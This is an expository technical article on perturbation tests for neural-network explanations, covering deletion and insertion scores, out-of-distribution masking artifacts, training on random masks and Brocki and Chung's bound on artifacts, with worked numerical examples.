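# Out-of-distribution artifacts in perturbation tests of neural-network explanations, and whether training on perturbed inputs removes them

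## How perturbation tests score an explanation

A perturbation test checks an explanation of a neural network's prediction by hiding parts of the input. For a photograph that the network labelled "dog", the explanation might give each pixel a score. The tester covers the highest-scoring pixels, runs the network on the altered photograph and measures how far the output for "dog" falls. A steep fall counts in the explanation's favour, on the reasoning that hiding the pixels the network relied on should lower its confidence. Researchers have compared explanation methods this way for about a decade, mostly on image classifiers but also on networks that process text.

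### Logits, probabilities and attribution maps

An image classifier computes one number, a logit, for each class from the pixel values of an image. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Logits of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "bird" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

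Some tests record a class's logit and others its probability. The two can move in opposite directions because the probability also depends on every other class's logit. Suppose one patch of the photograph adds 1 to the dog logit and 3 to the cat logit. Removing the patch leaves logits of 3, −1 and 1, so the dog logit falls but the dog probability rises to 0.87. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a patch a weak positive contributor and proves that its true contribution to the final probability is negative.

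An attribution map gives each input feature (a pixel, a patch or a word) a score for its importance to one prediction. The simplest of the methods that recur in the experiments is the vanilla gradient, the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly the logit responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a gradient shows which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, but doesn't show what in the existing picture supports the prediction "car".

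*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method averages the network's gradients along a straight line from a baseline image, usually black, to the real image. A pixel's score is its average gradient times the difference between its real and baseline values. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

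SmoothGrad averages the vanilla gradient over several copies of the image, each with random noise added, to smooth out some of the pixel-to-pixel variation in the scores. Squared SmoothGrad squares each of those gradients before averaging, so no score can be negative.

Grad-CAM uses the later layers of a convolutional network, which produce a stack of coarse grids that each show where some visual pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, then adds the grids up. The result is a blurry heatmap that highlights a region but has no pixel-level detail.

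Maps can be signed or unsigned. A negative score in a signed map means that the feature counts against the class, whereas an unsigned map records only the size of an effect. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, make both kinds from the same gradients. For an unsigned map, they add up the absolute values across the three colour channels. For a signed map, they first multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, because the gradient alone can have the wrong sign. For example, if *f*(*x*) = 2*x* and *x* is −3, the gradient is 2 although the input lowers the output by 6, and the product is −6. However, the multiplication gives any pixel with the value zero a score of zero, whatever its role.

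### A test step by step

Perturbation tests measure fidelity, also called faithfulness, which is how well an attribution map reflects what the network's output depends on. The tester sorts the pixels by attribution score and chooses a mask, the set of pixels to replace, which might start as the top-scoring 10%. An ordinary classifier requires a number at every position, so the tester fills the masked pixels with zeros, a blur, random noise or infilled estimates, and this choice affects the results. The tester then runs the network on the masked image, records the output for the class the network originally predicted, enlarges the mask and repeats.

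These outputs, plotted against the share of features masked, form the MIF curve (most important first; many papers write MoRF, for most relevant first). Masking from the lowest score upwards gives the LIF curve (least important first, or LeRF). A good map yields a MIF curve that drops early and a LIF curve that stays high until late, so Brocki and Chung measure fidelity by the area between the two. They plot each logit as a fraction of the intact image's logit, and average over 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, which has very small images, and 5,000 each from ImageNet and Food101, which have larger ones.

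In a hypothetical example, a network gives a photograph divided into four patches a dog logit of 10. The dog's face contributes 6, its legs 3, the grass 0 and a ball −1, and the logit is 2 when all four patches are removed. A correct map ranks the patches face, legs, grass, ball, from highest to lowest contribution, while a poor map ranks them grass, legs, face, ball.

| Dog logit after masking | 0 patches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
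|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map, MIF | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct map, LIF | 10 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor map, MIF | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor map, LIF | 10 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

With every logit divided by 10 and the points joined by straight lines, the correct map has an area of 0.90 under its LIF curve and 0.30 under its MIF curve, so the area between them is 0.60. For the poor map, both areas are 0.60 and the difference is zero, as it is on average for a random order. The correct map's LIF curve rises at first because the ball counted against "dog". An unsigned version of this map would rank by magnitude alone, placing the ball above the grass, and the area between its curves would shrink to 0.55.

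### Deletion, insertion and the measures for text

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the procedure the form that many later papers use. Its deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels disappear, most important first, and a low value is good. Its insertion score is the corresponding area as sharp pixels are restored to a heavily blurred copy of the image in the same order, and a high value is good because the probability should recover quickly.

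The insertion and deletion scores are closely related to the MIF and LIF curves. Keeping only the top 30% of pixels produces the same image as masking the bottom 70%. If both use the same replacement value, the insertion curve is therefore the LIF curve read backwards, and insertion minus deletion equals the area between the LIF and MIF curves. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion, so the match is only approximate in their case.

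Their own method, RISE, makes a map by running the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averaging the masks, each weighted by the resulting class probability. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE may have some advantage in these tests because they also mask parts of the image.

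For text, the corresponding measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language-processing networks. The explanation is a rationale, a snippet of the text that supports the output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the tester deletes the rationale, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only the rationale, so lower is better, despite the name. For example, a network might rate a film review as positive with probability 0.90. If that probability falls to 0.30 without the phrase "a delight throughout" and is 0.85 for the phrase alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

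### Why researchers do not simply check the answer

Nobody knows exactly which pixels drove a given prediction. Cai and colleagues call it a paradox that judging an explanation requires exact knowledge of how the network behaves, when people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

Explanations can instead be scored against human judgment. Many image collections include boxes that people drew around the objects, so one can count how often a map's highest score lands inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues also ran this comparison, but argued that it measures agreement with people. A network may have learned to recognise cars by the road around them. A map that highlights the road would then correctly show what the network uses, but would score badly for missing the car.

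Handwritten digits are a clearer example. The empty space to the left of a "3" distinguishes it from an "8", so a faithful map should give high scores to pixels without ink. An outline of the digit would look sensible but explain little. A perturbation test avoids relying on human opinion by scoring the map on how the network's own output changes, and it needs no labels or extra training.

### From a grey square to a standard score

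Masking was first used to produce explanations. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible.

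Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, used the idea to check maps made by a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share of it. They tested it on handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white, by flipping pixels from one to the other. On about 2,000 threes and fours, the output for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. To test negative scores, they computed maps of threes for the class "eight" and flipped the pixels that counted against "eight". Partway through, the network classified the threes as eights.

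Flipping has no obvious equivalent for a colour photograph. Samek and colleagues instead replaced 9 × 9 pixel squares with random values, starting with the highest-scoring square and stopping after 100, which covered 15.7% of the image. They summarised each run as the area over the MIF curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in output across all steps, including step zero. In the four-patch example, the correct map would get (0 + 6 + 9 + 9 + 8) / 5 = 6.4 and the poor map 4.0. On 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, layer-wise relevance propagation scored higher than gradient maps and an older method, deconvolution. Petsiuk and colleagues later extended the masking to every pixel and added insertion.

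Work from 2026 still relies on these measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes AOPC among its formal criteria and groups it with comprehensiveness by how it assesses a map. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce maps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a vision transformer classifier, their maps scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion, compared with 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. They concede that both scores are proxies for the quality of an explanation. They also trained on image regions instead of single pixels, partly because a network that controls every pixel could learn to exploit high-frequency artifacts, which are fine patterns that trigger weaknesses in the classifier. This risk is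 a reason not to treat a low deletion score as proof of fidelity.

The same scoring is also used for models that answer questions about pictures. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the model's input tokens (image patches and pieces of text), then remove or restore them in order and track the likelihood of the model's original response. They claim that across six visual reasoning benchmarks, their method has a 7.1% higher insertion score and an 18.0% lower deletion score when image and text tokens are ranked together.

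### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's accuracy on test images helps predict its behaviour on further images of the same sort. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary is not always sharp, but a photograph with 40% of its pixels set to black is well outside it for a network trained on intact photographs. Samek and colleagues found a milder case with unmasked pictures. Gradient maps for a scene classifier did worse than a random order on pictures from a collection it had not trained on, and they suggested that the classifier's function was poorly trained in that region of image space.

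The four-patch example assumed that masking the grass would leave the dog logit at 10. In a real network, a black square on the lawn may lower the logit even though it hides no evidence of the dog, since nothing in training determined how the network should respond to black squares. The MIF curve can therefore fall both because relevant information was removed and because the masked image is unlike the training data, and the curve alone does not show how much each contributed. Brocki and Chung warn that accuracy might drop considerably even when the masked pixels are truly unimportant. One map could beat another merely because its high-scoring pixels, once blacked out, form a pattern that disrupts the network more.

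## Why masked images mislead a network, and what training on them should change

### One fall, two possible causes

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that, without retraining the network, a tester can't tell whether accuracy fell because masking removed information or because the masked images differ from the training images.

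Hooker and colleagues illustrated the problem without using any explanation, by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network trained on intact pictures classified 76.68% of intact test pictures correctly, but only 0.5% of the masked ones. The same architecture trained from scratch on masked pictures reached 63.53%, averaged over five runs. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to identify most of the objects, but the original network couldn't use it.

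If the results are taken at face value, missing information accounts for about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost, and the original network's inability to process masked images accounts for the other 63. This split is only rough, because the retrained network is a different network and a better one might extract more information from the same pixels.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, wrote the ambiguity as a sum:

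observed fall = information part + artifact part

Brocki and Chung measure the observed fall in accuracy as the area above the MIF accuracy curve, up to a chosen share of masked pixels. The perturbation artifact is the part of this fall that doesn't come from removing information relevant to the network. A tester can measure only the total, although Brocki and Chung estimate an upper bound for the artifact. Gentler masking doesn't solve the problem, because a blur slight enough to create almost no artifacts also removes hardly any information. A heavier blur removes more information but is more likely to create artifacts.

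To give the two parts a definite size, one has to specify what the network ought to output when it sees only part of an image. With that reference output, the fall for a single prediction is

fall = (intact output − reference output) + (reference output − masked output)

where the first bracket is the information part and the second is the artifact part. Either can be negative. In the four-patch photograph, hiding the ball raised the dog logit for a good reason. A network can also be overconfident about a masked image, in which case the measured fall is smaller than the real loss of information.

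### An example with two features

The natural reference for a network's output on a masked image is the probability of the class given the visible features. The output can be far from this probability. For example, suppose a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, feature A matches the label 90% of the time, and feature B matches it 60% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent.

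When both features equal 1, the probability of seeing this pair is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if the label is 1 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 if the label is 0. The probability that the label is 1 is therefore 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.931. It falls to 0.60 without A and to 0.90 without B, so A is clearly the more important feature.

Suppose a network has learned the right answer for complete inputs but has never seen one with a missing feature. Its output for an incomplete input could be almost anything. For example, it might happen to give the correct 0.60 when A is missing but an arbitrary 0.40 when B is missing.

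| Input | Correct output | Correct fall | Network's output | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.931 | – | 0.931 | – |
| A missing, B = 1 | 0.600 | 0.331 | 0.600 | 0.331 |
| A = 1, B missing | 0.900 | 0.031 | 0.400 | 0.531 |

B looks more important than A, judging by this network's output. The observed fall for B is 0.531, of which 0.031 is the information part and 0.500 is the artifact part.

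The error also changes which explanation scores best in a perturbation test. Suppose the output is 0.50 when both features are missing. An attribution map that correctly ranks A first then has a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.658, while a map that wrongly ranks B first gets a better score of 0.558. If the network gave the correct 0.90 without B, the wrong map would score 0.808, worse than the correct map. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report such reversals in practice in *F-Fidelity*, where a test on an unaltered network sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that agreed with the known answer.

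If the artifact were the same size for every mask, it would do less harm, because it would lower the curves of all maps equally. The ranking changes in the example because the network handles one feature's absence much worse than the other's.

In principle, a network's outputs for complete inputs are enough to work out what it should output for incomplete ones. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, proved that only one way of extending a classifier to incomplete inputs agrees with the rules of probability. That way is to average the network's outputs over all the values the missing features could take, weighting each by its probability given the visible features. In the example, when A is 1, B is 1 with probability 0.58 and 0 with probability 0.42. The network's outputs for these two complete inputs are 0.931 and 0.857, and their weighted average is 0.90, which is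 the correct value.

For a photograph, this calculation would require the probability of every possible filling of the hidden area, given the visible pixels. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that nobody can obtain these probabilities directly from the data when inputs have many dimensions. A tester who covers the hidden area with a black square uses one filling, usually an implausible one, instead of averaging over all of them.

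### The objection that the cause is obvious

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the cause of the fall is unambiguous for any one trained network, because replacing some features changed that network's output. The output might have been different if the training data had included masked inputs, but that would have been a different network, and its behaviour can't settle what caused the fall in the original one.

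An experiment by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data supports this objection, although they intended it to show the need for retraining. They generated inputs with 16 features, only four of which contained a signal related to the label. All 16 contained a shared disturbance in differing amounts, plus a little independent noise. They fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Without refitting, the model's accuracy fell quickly, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. When they refitted the model after each removal, accuracy held up until 75% of the features were gone and the signal features began to be removed.

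However, the fixed model did use the 12 features without a signal. Least squares generally gives them non-zero weights because they help the model estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Without them, the disturbance stays in the fixed model's prediction and accuracy falls. A refitted model can cancel most of the disturbance using the four signal features alone. An explanation that scored some of those 12 highly would therefore be wrong about where the signal is, but right about what the fixed model uses.

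Whether such a fall counts as an artifact depends on what the tester wants to know. An engineer predicting how a deployed camera system will react to dirt on the lens needs the fixed network's actual response, however odd. Someone who asks what evidence the network found in an ordinary photograph needs a comparison with a sensible reference. Covert and colleagues' average provides a reference for a fixed network without retraining it, so the division into two parts doesn't require comparing two networks. That weakens Hase and colleagues' objection, but only in principle, because the average is hard to compute for photographs.

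### Outputs that the data do not determine

Hase and colleagues rejected the argument from ambiguity and offered what they considered a stronger reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs. Training examples determine a network's outputs only for inputs of the kind it trained on. For other inputs, its outputs depend largely on the random seed and the model's prior, which nobody intends an explanation to reflect. The random seed is the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The prior is the set of tendencies that the designer's choices give the model before it sees any labelled data.

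They illustrate this with a network trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder for missing text. Each input is a single word, so every masked input is just the mask token. A word's importance is then the network's output for that word minus its output for the mask token. The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so the network was never trained on what to output for it.

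Suppose two copies of this network, trained from different seeds, both give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first copy outputs 0.50 for the mask token, the word's importance is 0.45. If the second outputs 0.90, the importance is only 0.05. The importance scores differ by a factor of nine even though both copies learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. People who hear that a word was important assume that the network learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. They don't expect the word's score to depend on the random seed or on a setting such as the strength of regularisation. Likewise, if a perturbation test's score for an explanation depends on the seed, it doesn't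 measure the explanation's quality in the way readers assume.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds and settings also affect outputs for familiar inputs, so the argument is about degree. For familiar inputs, the training data push all copies of a network towards similar answers. How strongly the seed affects outputs for masked images has to be measured, and may vary with the architecture and the replacement value.

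Frye and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more mathematical argument. Features in real data usually obey constraints. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels, *p* and *q*, have the same value in every training image. Then the formulas *p*, *q* and *p* + 100(*p* − *q*) give identical outputs on all the training data. If both pixels are 1 and the tester sets *q* to 0, the formulas output 1, 0 and 101. A perturbation test would therefore give a different result for each formula, even though no amount of training data of the same kind could show which one a network had learned.

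Frye and colleagues showed this on census records, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained the network further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex, and the altered network still agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data. They then computed Shapley values, which measure a feature's importance as its average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. The usual method fills in missing features with values from other people's records, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. With this method, the importance of sex fell to zero in the altered network. When they filled in only values that were plausible given the rest of the record, the explanations of the two networks were similar.

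This case is more troubling than a badly chosen seed because someone could deliberately adjust a network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide what it uses on realistic ones. But it involves Shapley values and a table of personal data, so it does not show how large the effect is in tests on photographs.

### What training on random masks converges to

If masked images mislead a network because it saw none in training, the obvious remedy is to train it on some. In what Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training, each batch of training texts also includes a copy of every text with randomly chosen words removed and the label unchanged. Zheng and colleagues do something similar for images, text and time series by fine-tuning (further training) an existing network. Both use explanation-independent masking, which selects what to hide at random.

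Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that, under ideal conditions, a network trained with random masks will output the probability of the class given the visible features for any masked input. This is the reference output from the two-feature example.

The proof starts with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. For one example, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident in the correct label and large when it is confident in a wrong one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all examples.

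With random masks, this average runs over images, labels and masks. Because the masks are independent of the images and labels, one can sort the training examples by mask and treat each group separately:

average loss = sum over all masks of (probability of the mask × average loss under that mask)

Every image in a group has the same positions hidden, and the images and labels have the same distribution as in the full data. Knowing an image's group therefore doesn't help predict its class. The network's task is to predict the label from the visible part of the image.

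Next, take all the examples in one group that share the same visible content. Let *p* be the share of them with label 1, and let *q* be the network's output for label 1. The network can't tell these examples apart, so it must give the same output for all of them. Their average loss is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which holds only when *q* = *p*. So the best output is the true share of label 1 among the examples with that visible content. With more than two classes, the loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero only when they are equal. A network that gives the best output for every mask and every visible content also has the lowest possible total loss.

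In the two-feature example, nine in ten training cases with A equal to 1 and B missing have label 1. For these cases, an output of 0.40 gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.876 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.325 for an output of 0.90. The network could give an arbitrary output of 0.40 earlier because its training data contained no such cases. Once they are included, training moves the output towards 0.90, whatever the seed.

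In a variant that stays closer to the original network, Frye and colleagues train a second model on masked inputs to reproduce that network's outputs instead of the labels. The second model's best output is the average that Covert and colleagues derived, taken over the original network's outputs. This matches the best output of a model trained on labels only if the original network is perfect on complete inputs. Suppose the original network ignores B and always outputs 0.99 when A is 1. When B is missing, the second model converges to the network's output of 0.99, while a model trained on labels converges to 0.90, the value that describes the data.

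The result suggests that networks trained on random masks should classify randomly masked images more accurately, and that copies trained from different seeds should agree more closely on them. Hiding irrelevant pixels should reduce performance only slightly, so LIF curves should stay high for longer. MIF curves may also become less steep, even for a good attribution map, because the network can make better use of the pixels that remain. Hase and colleagues observed something like this in text, where explanations often had lower comprehensiveness scores after counterfactual training. A less steep MIF curve is therefore not evidence that the explanations have got worse.

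Better accuracy on masked images is limited evidence that training has removed the artifacts, because accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first. A network could rank the right class first for most masked images and still give it a probability far from the correct value, which would distort a test that records probabilities.

### When the result fails

A real network gets close to this ideal only under four conditions. It must have enough capacity and training data, and it must be able to distinguish the replacement value from real content. Its training must also have good mask coverage, meaning that the training masks include the kinds used in the test, and those masks must be independent of the images and labels.

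Capacity matters because a single network has to solve a different prediction problem for each mask, and *n* features have 2ⁿ possible masks. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that number has more than 15,000 digits. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of these masks, so the network must generalise to the rest. If it generalises badly, its outputs for masked images will be too vague, or wrong in ways that depend on the mask. Its accuracy on intact images may also fall, although in Hase and colleagues' experiments the average drop was only 0.7 percentage points.

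Jethani and colleagues checked the effect of limited capacity on three artificial datasets with 11 features, few enough to train a separate network for each of the 2,048 masks. They used both these networks and EVAL-X, their single network trained on random masks, to score the features chosen by four explanation methods. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

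EVAL-X's scores were lower than the separate networks' in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.027. Both approaches ranked the same method first on every dataset. On the first dataset, though, they ranked two of the other methods in opposite orders. Those two methods scored 0.742 and 0.740 with EVAL-X, and 0.759 and 0.767 with the separate networks. Even with 11 features, a single network may be too imprecise to separate explanations of nearly equal quality. Photographs have thousands of times as many features, and the check can't be repeated for them.

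Mask coverage matters because the training loss is a sum over masks, each weighted by its probability. A mask that never occurs in training has zero probability, so the loss does not constrain the network's output for it. If training hid only A in the two-feature example, the network could still output 0.40 when B is missing.

Training may not prepare a network for the masks used in a test, even when every mask is possible in training. EVAL-X hides each feature with a probability of one half, so all masks are equally likely. Applied to the single pixels of a 224 × 224 image, this procedure would hide 25,088 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 112. Practically every training mask would hide between 49% and 51% of the image. A test that hides the top 10% would therefore use masks that are possible in theory but never occur in training. The masks would also differ in shape, because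 hiding pixels independently scatters small holes across the image, whereas many attribution maps select compact regions.

Training therefore has to vary how much of the input is masked as well as where. In training, Hase and colleagues randomly keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, the same shares as in their sufficiency test. Zheng and colleagues also limit the test so that it never removes a larger share of the input than the maximum used in fine-tuning. This keeps the amount of masking within the training range, but the masks may still differ in shape or position.

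The independence condition rules out masks that reveal something about the label. Suppose training hides B in 80% of cases with label 1 and 20% of cases with label 0. Among cases where A is 1 and B is hidden, the share with label 1 is (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973. A network trained on these cases would learn to treat a hidden B as evidence for label 1, so its output would rise from 0.931 to 0.973 when the tester hid B.

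Masks can also reveal the content they are supposed to hide. If training hides B only when B is 0, a missing B means B is 0, so the best output when A is 1 and B is missing is 0.857 instead of 0.90.

Both problems are forms of mask leakage. An extreme example comes from L2X, an explanation method that jointly trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from them. On handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. A pixel's value reveals very little about the digit, but the first network could use the pixel's position as a code, with one region of the image standing for "3" and another for "8". The 784 possible positions are more than enough to encode ten digits.

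EVAL-X, whose training masks contained no such code, reached only 11.4% from the same pixels, which is close to guessing. Its score may be low partly because it almost never saw a single visible pixel in training, where hiding each pixel with a probability of one half left about 392 visible. But the gap between 11.4% and 96.0% is far too large to attribute to anything but the code.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), is open to the same problem. It trains new networks on images masked according to the attribution map under test, so the shape of the mask can depend on the image and its class. Masks need to be independent of the image and its class only during training. In a perturbation test, they always depend on the image because they follow the attribution map. But if a network was trained on random masks, the shape of a mask did not predict the class during training,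 so the network should base its output on the visible pixels alone.

The proof's remaining condition is that the network can tell from its input which features are missing. Jethani and colleagues ensure this by using a mask value that no real feature can take. Covert and colleagues mention another option, which is to give the network the mask as an extra input. Many image experiments just use zeros. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), training with missing features trains a network to treat zeros as missing values rather than as features that happen to be zero. This can only work fully if real features are rarely zero.

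In the two-feature example, zero is also an ordinary value. A network trained only on complete inputs would treat a hidden A as a real 0 and output 0.143 instead of 0.60. Training on random masks reduces the confusion between real and substituted zeros but can't remove it. If training replaces each feature with 0 half of the time, the network's best output is 0.465 when A is input as 0 and B as 1, and 0.887 when A is input as 1 and B as 0. A still looks more important than B, as it should, but hiding A lowers the output by 0.466, about 40% more than the correct 0.331.

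A network can learn to recognise a large square of pure black in a photograph as a mask, because such squares are rare in nature. A single black pixel is harder to identify as a mask. The ambiguity is worst for white digits on a black background. If the tester blacks out the empty space to the left of a "3", the image and the output stay exactly the same, even though that space distinguishes the digit from an "8". Training with black masks can even make the network less certain about intact images of a "3", because a mask might be hiding the left side of an "8".

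## Artifacts measured in networks trained only on intact inputs

Several researchers have looked for artifacts in networks trained only on intact inputs. Some calculate the most that artifacts could contribute to a drop in the output, while others find cases where the output changes even though no relevant evidence was removed.

### Masking an image with another image's mask

Brocki and Chung calculated such an upper limit in 2022 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ranked the pixels of each validation image by vanilla gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad, and also at random. They then replaced a growing share of the pixels with blurred ones and recorded the network's accuracy.

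*F* is the area above the MIF accuracy curve, up to a chosen share of masked pixels, and *U* is the corresponding area for the LIF curve. Dividing either area by the share of masked pixels gives the average drop in accuracy over that range, so an *F* of 0.06 at 20% means that accuracy was 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 percentage points lower on average.

Each area has an information part and an artifact part. With capital letters for the parts of *F* and small letters for the parts of *U*,

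*F* = *I* + *A*

*U* = *i* + *a*

To limit *A*, the artifact part of the MIF loss, Brocki and Chung ran a control in which they masked each image with the mask of another, randomly chosen image. They also shifted this mask horizontally and vertically by random distances of 10 to 100 pixels. Objects in ImageNet tend to be near the centre, so an unshifted mask would often cover the right area by chance.

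Let a prime mark the results with borrowed masks. The difference between the two areas is then

*F*′ − *U*′ = (*I*′ − *i*′) + (*A*′ − *a*′)

A borrowed mask has no relation to the image's content. Its highest-ranked pixels should therefore be no more informative than its lowest-ranked ones, which makes the first bracket roughly zero. Brocki and Chung also assume that a borrowed mask creates artifacts as strong, on average, as a mask on its own image. This allows them to replace *A*′ − *a*′ with *A* − *a*, which gives

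*A* ≈ *a* + *F*′ − *U*′

The value of *a* is unknown, but it can't exceed *U* if removing information never raises accuracy. The upper limit on the artifact part is therefore

*A* ≤ *U* + *F*′ − *U*′

If this limit is δ, the part of *F* due to lost information lies between *F* − δ and *F*. For example, if *F* is 0.10, *U* is 0.01, *F*′ is 0.06 and *U*′ is 0.05, then artifacts account for at most 0.02 of *F*, and lost information accounts for 0.08 to 0.10.

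For the 40% results, Brocki and Chung used a tighter version that takes *U* and *U*′ from squared SmoothGrad for every method, because squared SmoothGrad had the smallest *U*. To be cautious, they also counted a negative *F*′ − *U*′ as zero. The table gives their values for *F* and δ, multiplied by 100, and the resulting intervals for the information part.

| Ranking | *F*, 20% masked | δ | Information part | *F*, 40% masked | δ | Information part |
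|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4–3.8 | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9–12.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5–4.8 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2–14.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8–6.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3–17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5–5.7 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8–16.8 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3–2.1 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1–8.1 |

For SmoothGrad at 20%, artifacts account for at most 1 of the 30 percentage points of average loss. None of the intervals at 20% overlap, so artifacts within these limits could not change the ranking of the methods. At 40%, only SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad can no longer be ranked against each other. The limit is loosest for the random ranking, where artifacts could account for up to 37% of the loss at 40%.

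The 40% values also give an indirect measure of how much a mask's position matters. A random ranking is still random on another image, so its *F*′ should also be about 8.1. For squared SmoothGrad's limit to be 3.0, its borrowed LIF masks must have a *U*′ between 5.1 and 6.1, whereas its own LIF masks have a *U* of at most 1.0. The average loss of accuracy is thus 13 to 15 percentage points with masks in the wrong place and at most 2.5 with masks in the right place. The masks have similar shapes and the blur is the same, so both losses would be large if blurred patches disrupted the network wherever they were.

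Hooker and colleagues' experiment suggested a much larger artifact. However, they replaced 90% of the pixels with a flat colour, while Brocki and Chung stopped at 40% and used a blur. Beyond 40%, *U* grew considerably and the limit became too loose to be useful. A deletion score that continues until every pixel is removed includes this range, so the reassuring values in the table don't apply to it.

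### How the limit could be wrong

The choice of blur affects what the limit means. To choose a blur that removed enough information, Brocki and Chung blurred whole images with filters of different radii and required accuracy to drop to zero, which led them to a radius of 14. Zero accuracy only shows that this network can't recognise a fully blurred image, and doesn't prove that the information is gone. Hooker and colleagues' original network did almost as badly on images that a retrained network could often classify.

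The assumption about borrowed masks is harder to defend. Brocki and Chung argue that their artifacts are not specific to an image, unlike adversarial patterns, which are small changes optimised to make a network misclassify a given image. But a gradient map is also specific to one image, and marks the pixels to which the network's response is most sensitive. Masking those pixels may disrupt the network more on that image than on another, in which case *A* is larger than *A*′ and the limit is too low. Brocki and Chung didn't test this.

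The shape of a mask can cause a similar error. Random masking leaves sharp pixels next to the blurred ones, so the network may still recover much of the detail. A compact mask of the same size blurs a whole region and probably removes more information, even if neither mask depends on the image. The tighter version compares every method with squared SmoothGrad, so it may set the limit too low for rankings that scatter their pixels more.

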